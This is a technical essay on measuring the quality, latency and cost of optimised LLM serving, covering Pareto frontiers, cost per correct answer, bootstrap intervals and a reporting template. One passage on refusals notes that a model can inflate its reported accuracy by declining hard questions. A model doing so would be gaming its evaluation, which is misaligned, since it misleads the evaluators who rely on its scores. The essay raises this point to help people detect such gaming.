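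One fault misrouted some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a later change in load balancing raised the share to 16% at its worst. A second fault occasionally put foreign characters or broken syntax into replies. The third came from an optimisation. To choose the next token quickly, the server used an approximate method of finding the most probable ones, and a compiler bug sometimes made it leave out the most probable token.

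Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check that, but the three faults are enough to explain the complaints. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted it took too long to notice the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says the early reports looked like normal variation. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had mitigated all the faults by 12 September, more than a month after the first one appeared.

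Some arithmetic shows why averages didn't reveal the misrouting. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points more likely to fail, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by 0.16 points, too little for any ordinary test to detect. Misrouting 16% would lower it by 3.2 points. Yet even at 0.8%, many users would notice something. If each request were routed independently, a person who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Anthropic found that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message during the incident.

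Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second episode, a set of complaints in spring 2026, to three changes in its coding product and related tools, and reports that the API was unaffected. None of the changes involved inference, and one was an instruction to keep replies short. InfoQ (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's internal evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product caught any of the three. A test that calls the model directly would also have missed them, because it bypasses the product's prompts and settings.

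### Monitoring quality after launch

An operator can find most of the faults above without grading any answers. Production logs can show the share of replies that reach the output limit, end early or time out; the number of reasoning tokens per request; and the share of tool calls that fail OpenRouter's three checks. Breaking each figure down by server type, software version and region can reveal a few misconfigured servers even when the overall average barely changes.

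Logs don't show whether a complete, well-formed answer is correct, so the operator also needs a fixed test set with known answers. It should send the questions through the same route as customers' requests, with the product's own prompts, and spread them over every type of server. Keeping the questions, settings and scoring rule unchanged makes results from different days comparable. If a judge model scores the replies and its provider updates it, the operator should rescore some old replies to check whether the scores have shifted.

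Repeated runs separate a real decline from ordinary variation. If the operator runs 500 questions a day and the variance between attempts at the same question averages 0.1, one run has a standard error of 1.4 points. An alarm at the usual 5% level would go off by chance about 18 times a year, and people would soon ignore it. Setting the alarm at three standard errors reduces that to about once in two years, but a single run would then need a drop of about 4 points to have an even chance of triggering it. Averaging nine days of runs lowers that drop to 1.4 points, if the operator has measured the baseline with many more runs. It makes sense to use both the single-run alarm, for sudden failures, and the nine-day alarm, for slow declines.

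In a canary release, the operator tries a change on a small share of traffic, say 5%, before releasing it to everyone. They then compare the new version with the old one and widen the release in steps if nothing has gone wrong. Assigning users at random makes the comparison fair, and keeping each user on one version stops a conversation from switching models halfway. Detecting a rise in failed tool calls from 2% to 3% takes roughly 3,000 calls on each version, which a busy service can collect in hours. It takes more if a few heavy users make most of the calls.

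Changes to routing, compilers, prompts and output limits need a canary release as much as new weights do. The model itself had not changed in either of Anthropic's incidents. The operator should also keep the old version ready to restore and compare complaint rates between users of the old and new versions, since users noticed both problems before Anthropic's own tests detected them.

Customers of an endpoint can't roll out its updates in stages, but they can choose a specific provider instead of leaving the choice to a router, and run their own test set on a schedule. Providers change their software without notice, so a published score describes the endpoint only on the day of the test. In July 2026, according to Moustafa, Fireworks scored 46% on the tool-calling test, about 30 points below the other providers. A customer who chose a provider from the June results would have needed a new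 test to discover this.

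## How should quality, latency and cost be presented together?

The best presentation is a table of each configuration's task score, latency and cost, shortened using a Pareto frontier. This removes any configuration that is worse than another on at least one measure and no better on the rest. To choose among those that remain, an operator has to set a lowest acceptable score and a longest acceptable wait, or put a price on errors and delays.

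### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. Here is an invented example.

| Configuration | Correct answers | Seconds per answer | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 16-bit | 80.0% | 10 | \$4.00 |
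| B: 8-bit weights | 79.6% | 7 | \$2.60 |
| C: 4-bit weights | 77.5% | 5 | \$1.90 |
| D: 4-bit weights, larger batch | 77.5% | 9 | \$1.20 |
| E: 3-bit weights, slow kernel | 70.0% | 6 | \$2.00 |
| F: 4-bit weights, faulty cache | 0% | 4 | \$1.10 |

C dominates E because it is more accurate, faster and cheaper. Nothing dominates the other five, so they form the frontier. F is on the frontier despite getting every answer wrong, because it is the fastest and cheapest.

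In practice, a frontier can rule out a large share of the options. Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs*, tested 13 ways of quantising six models on repairing faulty Java programs, and found that 48% of the configurations were dominated by another. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents, found that on average fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. The three models most often on the frontier still differed about tenfold in cost.

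Which systems are on the frontier also depends on the measures used. If latency were ignored, D would dominate C. On the agent leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but for accuracy and dollar cost in only one.

### Completing the choice with limits

The simplest way to choose from a frontier is to put limits on all the measures except one and then optimise that one:

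$$\text{minimise cost, subject to score} \geq \text{quality floor and latency} \leq \text{limit}$$

With an accuracy floor of 77% and a latency limit of 8 seconds, only B and C qualify, and C is chosen because it is cheaper. Raising the floor to 79% rules out C and leaves B. Keeping the floor at 77% but allowing 9 seconds makes D the choice. An operator with a fixed budget can instead choose the most accurate configuration that costs no more than, say, \$2 per 1,000 answers.

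This rule never requires choosing a dominated configuration, because any configuration that dominates it would also meet the limits and cost no more. The floor also excludes F, which the frontier alone could not do. Operators should set the limits before they see the results, as with the margin of an equivalence test, and then check how much slightly different limits would change the choice. In the example, moving from C to B costs \$0.70 more per 1,000 answers and gains 21 correct ones, or about 3.3 cents per additional correct answer. Moving from B to A gains four more, at 35 cents each.

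SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares hardware this way, fixing the speed per user and listing each system's cost at that speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, NVIDIA's B300 costs \$1.41 per million tokens and its GB200 NVL72 costs \$5.92. The entry for AMD's MI355X is "cannot reach @200". A table with a quality floor could similarly mark configurations that score below it.

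Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* plots an index of model quality against cost, time and output tokens per task, with a Pareto line and a shaded "most attractive quadrant". In effect, the chart's designer has chosen a quality floor and a budget, so a reader with different needs should ignore the shading and use the numbers.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score gives a complete ranking, which is convenient when there are many configurations. The usual method rescales each measure from 0 for the worst configuration to 1 for the best, and then takes a weighted average. With equal weights, the invented configurations score as follows.

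| Configuration | All six included | Without F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| E | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.67 | – |

F gets no answers right, but it outranks A and B because it is fast and cheap. Removing F also changes how the others compare. A score of 70%, which looks close to the best with F in the table, becomes the worst, and E drops from second place to below B and D, although nothing about E has changed.

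Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, avoid this by expressing everything in dollars. If $C$ is the inference cost of a question, $L$ the latency and $R$ the probability of a correct answer, then

$$\text{expected cost per question} = C + \lambda_L L + \lambda_E (1 - R)$$

where $\lambda_L$ is what the operator would pay to save a second and $\lambda_E$ what it would pay to avoid one error. These are still weights, but an operator can argue about them using evidence from its own business. Adding or removing a configuration doesn't change the others' scores.

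The price of an error is often hard to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson first give a figure of about \$1,000, but their calculation from the cost and frequency of malpractice suits comes to \$333. Neither figure includes the harm to patients who never sue. They recommend finding the best model over a range of prices, since the same model is often best across much of the range. In the invented example, if waiting costs nothing, D is the best choice when an error costs between about 0.01 and 6.7 cents, B is best between 6.7 and 35 cents, and A is best above 35 cents. An operator who knows only that an error costs several dollars can therefore choose A without a better estimate.

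Zellinger and Thomson show that, under certain mathematical conditions, choosing configurations by price or by limits produces the same frontier, because each set of limits corresponds to some set of prices. With a short list of configurations, choosing by price can miss some that would be selected using limits.

Mixing configurations can fill such gaps. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) draw straight lines between points on their frontier, because an operator can send a random share of requests to each of two agents. Sending half the requests to B and half to D would give 78.6% correct answers for \$1.90, a higher accuracy than C at the same cost. But half the answers would take 9 seconds, so the mixture fails an 8-second limit on each answer even though its average is 8 seconds.

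### Ratios such as accuracy per dollar

A ratio such as correct answers per dollar needs no weights and suits bulk work in which wrong answers are easy to discard. However, a low enough price can make up for almost any loss of accuracy. E gets 350 correct answers per dollar and B gets 306, so E ranks higher even though it makes almost 10 more errors per hundred answers. A model with 40% accuracy at \$0.50 per 1,000 answers would get 800 per dollar, more than any model in the table.

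Refusals can also distort cost per correct answer. *Inherited Weights* (2026), which argues for using this measure where errors carry liability, warns that a model can raise its reported accuracy by declining hard questions if the evaluator counts only the answered ones. The total cost should therefore cover every question asked, and the report should give the share that the model answered.

### Radar charts

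A radar chart gives each measure its own axis from a common centre and joins a configuration's values into a polygon. *MoE-CAP* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses one with axes for cost, accuracy and performance to compare systems that run mixture-of-experts models. Readers can see at a glance what each system gives up. On NVIDIA A5000 chips, for example, MoE-Infinity and SGLang both scored 91.1% on GSM8K with Qwen3-30B-A3B. MoE-Infinity's hardware cost almost 60% less, but it took 0.15 seconds per token, compared with 0.058 for SGLang.

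The second example shows that the choice of cost axis can change which system looks better. It compares MoE-Infinity with an FP8 version in SGLang on a larger model, with power draw in watts on the cost axis. MoE-Infinity looks better because it draws less power. But SGLang produces more than 75 times as many tokens per second for about 2.7 times the power, so MoE-Infinity uses over 20 times as much energy per token.

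The polygon's area is also misleading. *OrigamiPlot* (2024) warns that readers easily mistake it for an overall score, even though rearranging the axes changes it. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) explains that the area between two axes depends on the values on both, so each measure's visual weight depends on its neighbours. An origami plot removes this dependence by adding auxiliary axes between the main ones.

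On a radar chart with three axes, each axis is next to both others, so their order doesn't matter, but their scaling still does. On the 0-to-1 scale used for the weighted scores, A has the best accuracy and the worst latency and cost, so its polygon is a line with no area. F, which is always wrong, fills a third of the chart. A radar chart can reasonably show the strengths of two or three systems that have already passed the quality floor, if the actual values appear next to it.

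### From cost per token to cost per correct answer

The cost per million tokens is the chip's hourly price divided by the number of tokens, in millions, that it produces in an hour. At \$2.52 an hour, a chip that produces 700 tokens per second costs \$1.00 per million tokens, and an optimisation that raises throughput to 1,000 tokens per second cuts this to \$0.70.

This assumes that the chip is busy for the whole hour. If traffic uses 40% of its capacity on average, the \$1.00 becomes \$2.50. An operator who owns the hardware can replace the rental price with the cost of buying and powering it, spread over its lifetime, as Jiang and colleagues do. SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* adds that readers must check which tokens a figure counts. For a request with 512 tokens in and 128 out, dividing the bill by output tokens alone gives a figure five times as high as dividing it by all tokens.

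The cost of a correct answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes and how often it is right:

$$\text{cost per correct answer} = \frac{\text{price per token} \times \text{tokens per answer}}{\text{share of answers that are correct}}$$

Suppose the reference model writes 2,000 tokens per answer and gets 80% right, while the optimised one writes 2,500 and gets 76% right.

| | Reference | Optimised | Change |
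|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens | \$1.00 | \$0.70 | −30% |
| Tokens per answer | 2,000 | 2,500 | +25% |
| Cost per answer | \$0.00200 | \$0.00175 | −12.5% |
| Correct answers | 80% | 76% | −4 points |
| Cost per correct answer | \$0.00250 | \$0.00230 | −8% |

A 30% saving per token becomes a saving of about 8% per correct answer. Most of the difference comes from the extra tokens.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) also interpret the formula as the expected cost of retrying a problem until the model solves it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $R$, solving the problem takes $1/R$ attempts on average. This has to be calculated separately for each problem. If a model always solves half the problems and solves the other half 60% of the time, its average accuracy is 80%, which suggests 1.25 attempts per problem, but the true average is 1.33. The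 expected cost is infinite for a problem the model never solves.

Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by letting a human expert take over. With this option, an AIME 2024 problem cost \$14.67 on average with GPT-4o mini and \$2.03 with o3-mini. The models are old, but the results show how a model with more expensive tokens can be much cheaper to use, because it leaves fewer problems for the expert.

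Retrying also requires some way to recognise a wrong answer. If a person has to check each answer at a cost of 50 cents, the optimisation raises the cost per correct answer from 62.8 cents to 66.0 cents.

Cost per correct answer leaves out the cost of wrong answers that reach users when nobody checks them. By that measure, the optimised model in the example would break even with the reference at an accuracy of only 70%. Zellinger and Thomson's formula includes the cost of errors. The optimised model saves \$0.00025 per question but gets four more wrong in every hundred, so it is worth using only if an error costs less than $0.00025/0.04$, or about 0.6 cents. Most errors in customer service or programming cost more than that.

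### The Pareto Atlas

In *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas*, Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues (2026) put many optimisations on the same axes, then used limits to choose the best. They measured 54 configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in vLLM on three NVIDIA GPUs: the inexpensive L4, the A100 and the H100. Each request had 512 input tokens and 128 output tokens. They then fitted a simulator to these measurements and used it to estimate results for combinations they had not run.

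They tested quality at four precision settings on 200 GSM8K questions. Strict scoring accepted only answers in the expected format, while flexible scoring accepted the number anywhere in the reply.

| Setting | Correct, strict rule | Correct, flexible rule | Time per output token, relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 153 | 160 | 1 |
| FP8 weights | 152 | 161 | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| 4-bit AWQ weights | 144 | 162 | 0.34 (L4) to 0.53 (H100) |
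| FP8 KV cache | 0 | 0 | throughput normal |

The faulty FP8 cache would have passed a benchmark that measured only speed. The group of configurations with that cache was also on the Pareto frontier, because no others were as fast. Half of the 36 configurations on the simulated grid were on the frontier. Tumkur and colleagues excluded the faulty group by requiring at least 95% of the 16-bit score.

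Most models lose little quality with an FP8 cache, so this result reflects one model and its settings more than the format. Tumkur and colleagues had not calibrated the cache's scales, and they suggest that calibration might prevent the collapse.

The same floor narrowly excluded 4-bit AWQ. Under the strict rule, the floor was 95% of 153, or 145.35, so a model needed 146 correct answers, and AWQ had 144. With two more, AWQ would have won the low-cost category, because it was cheaper than the winning configuration. AWQ had the highest score of all under the flexible rule, so it failed the strict one because of formatting. That matters to an operator whose software reads the answers, but hardly at all to one whose users read them.

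Tumkur and colleagues acknowledge that the result is within their sampling error, which they give as ±3 points. But 3 points is about one standard error for a score near 76% on 200 questions, so a 95% interval would be almost ±6 points. The test is also too small to support their description of FP8 weights as "effectively lossless". If 9% of the answers switched between right and wrong, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy would run from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 2.9.

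The winning configurations are even less certain. The winner for throughput and low cost combines FP8 weights, batching and sparse attention, in which the model reads only part of the earlier text, on an A100 at \$0.106 per million tokens. The winner for low latency is a quantised configuration with sparse attention on an H100, at \$4.62 per million tokens. Standard vLLM doesn't implement sparse attention for this model, so the effect of sparse attention is entirely simulated. The winners' listed scores, 74.2% and 74.6%, don't match any of the four measured scores and presumably include an assumed penalty. Both exceed the 72.7% minimum by less than one standard error.

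The simulator's accuracy is also hard to judge. It reproduces all 54 measurements exactly, but only because Tumkur and colleagues fitted it to them. Their only other figure, a drift of less than 1.5% between measuring sessions, shows that the measurements are repeatable, not that the simulator can predict a combination nobody has run. They advise measuring directly before any decision near the edge of the frontier.

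The study also can't provide a cost per correct answer, because it measured speed on replies of exactly 128 tokens and accuracy on a different task. Any extra tokens the 4-bit model wrote are therefore missing from its cost. The study covers only one small model and one maths test, so it provides little evidence about long documents, code or tool calls.

Its method is still worth copying. The measurements cost \$18 in total, so almost anyone could afford to run the full 1,319 questions of GSM8K. Tumkur and colleagues also give their hourly prices, from July 2026, and test how much those prices affect the results. If the A100's price of \$1.39 an hour rose by half, the L4 would rank first for low cost and for meeting the quality floor most cheaply.

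### Showing uncertainty on a frontier

Drawing a frontier through measured averages means treating tiny differences as real. In the Atlas, the 16-bit model answers just one more question correctly than the FP8 model under the strict rule. Without that lead, the FP8 model would dominate it.

For optimised models, the clearest chart plots each configuration's change in score from the reference model, with an interval for that change computed from paired differences. A horizontal line marks the quality floor. A configuration passes if its whole interval is above the line, fails if its whole interval is below, and should otherwise be marked as undecided. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences over one error bar per configuration, which can't generally show which differences are significant (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025).

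The bootstrap extends this to the frontier as a whole:

1. Draw a random sample of the test questions with replacement, as many as in the original test, and score every configuration on that same sample.
2. Draw latency and throughput in the same way from repeated timing runs.
3. Recalculate the floor, the frontier and the winner.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and record how often each configuration passes the floor, is on the frontier and wins.

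The Atlas doesn't give the number of flips, but assumed numbers can show what the method would add. If AWQ got 17 questions wrong that the 16-bit model got right, and 8 right that the 16-bit model got wrong, it would pass the 95% floor in about 40% of resamples. Reporting that percentage would describe the evidence much better than reporting only that AWQ fails.

These percentages also show where more testing would help. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) estimates the probability that one option dominates another and takes more measurements only while that probability is neither low nor high. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) applies a similar idea to human votes between pairs of models. Its algorithm stops testing models whose status is clear and finds the right frontier with a probability chosen in advance, such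 as 95%.

Shan and colleagues also use a stricter definition of dominance, under which a model leaves the frontier only if another is better on every measure, so two models that tie on one measure can both stay. This suits a public leaderboard, because a reader may care only about the measure on which they tie. An operator who wants a short list can instead loosen the definition by treating a small loss of quality as no loss. If an equivalence test shows that B is within 2 points of A, B's lower cost and latency are enough to rule A out. Each configuration should be tested against the reference model rather than its nearest neighbour, because small losses add up. A model at 77% is within 2 points of one at 78.5%, which is within 2 points of one at 80%, but the first and last differ by 3 points.

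When an operator picks the best of many configurations, the winner has often been lucky. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues report that at least one quantised version repaired more bugs than the original in 11 of 12 comparisons. But each comparison included 13 quantised versions and only one original. If all 14 were equally good and their scores varied independently, the original would come first only one time in 14, so some quantised version would beat it in about 11 of 12 comparisons by chance. Some versions were in fact badly damaged, and one improvement, from 43 repaired bugs to 82, is far too large to be luck. Even so, an operator should test the chosen configuration again on new questions before relying on its score.

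*Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (2025) is a good example of how to present a frontier with statistics. It plots accuracy against average cost per question on a logarithmic scale, gives bootstrap intervals, and compares the best configuration with each of the others using exact McNemar tests, corrected for multiple comparisons.

### A reporting template

A point on a chart is valid only for the conditions under which it was measured. Every quantised model that Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested ran more slowly than the original, by up to 886%, because the team used default settings in the Transformers library and served one request at a time. In the Atlas, the 4-bit model took about a third to a half as long per token as the 16-bit one. A report that gave only "4-bit" and a speed would make these results look contradictory.

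Agrawal and colleagues offer a checklist for the speed half of such a report. It covers whether the baseline was tuned as much as the new system, whether the workloads are varied, whether the latencies would be acceptable in practice, and whether the report gives several percentiles. Of the 12 published systems they assessed, only three had been tested on sufficiently varied workloads and only five had properly reported the spread of latencies. Tuning the baseline matters because an improvement can come mostly from better engineering rather than the proposed method. One system's reported throughput was 1.91 times that of its baseline, but its central idea contributed only 16% when its developers tested it separately. The checklist does not cover whether the answers are correct, so a complete report must also include quality measures.

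Cost figures should include the date of the prices used. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts alongside dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate the costs at current prices.

The outputs for each question are the most useful thing to release, because they let others calculate the flips, try a different scoring rule or test a different margin. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, works from a table of individual questions for this reason. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues published every generated patch. One 4-bit version of Llama-3-8B repaired 58 bugs and the original repaired 61, so the two would be almost the same point on a frontier, but only 29 bugs were repaired by both.

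The template below uses invented figures that match the worked example above. Arrows run from the reference model to the optimised one.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Hardware | one 80 GB GPU, with model and power limit |
| Price and date | \$2.52 an hour, rented, 1 December 2026 |
| Software | serving program and version, launch command, checksum of the model files |
| Precision of weights | 16-bit → 4-bit GPTQ, groups of 128, calibration data named |
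| Precision of activations and KV cache | 16-bit for both models |
| Speculative decoding | none (otherwise, the drafter and the acceptance rule) |
| Tuning | same search over batch sizes for both models |
| Load | 32 simultaneous requests |
| Prompt length | median 900 tokens, P90 3,000 |
| Output length | natural stopping, limit of 16,384 tokens |
| Throughput | 700 → 1,000 output tokens per second |
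| Time to first token, P50 / P90 / P99 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 s → 0.4 / 0.8 / 1.9 s |
| Time per output token, P50 / P90 / P99 | 45 / 52 / 60 ms → 31 / 37 / 44 ms |
| Time to finish, P50 / P90 / P99 | 85 / 170 / 300 s → 74 / 160 / 310 s |
| Tokens per task, including hidden reasoning | 2,000 → 2,500 |
| Replies cut off at the limit | 0.5% → 1.2% |
| Task score | 80.0% → 76.0% on 2,600 questions, with a separate row for each task |
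| Flips | 208 from right to wrong, 104 from wrong to right |
| Loss, with paired 90% interval | 4.0 points (2.9 to 5.1) |
| Margin, fixed before testing | 2 points; the optimised model fails |
| Cost per million output tokens | \$1.00 → \$0.70 |
| Cost per correct answer | \$0.0025 → \$0.0023 |
| Released data | every question, reply, token count and mark, for both models |
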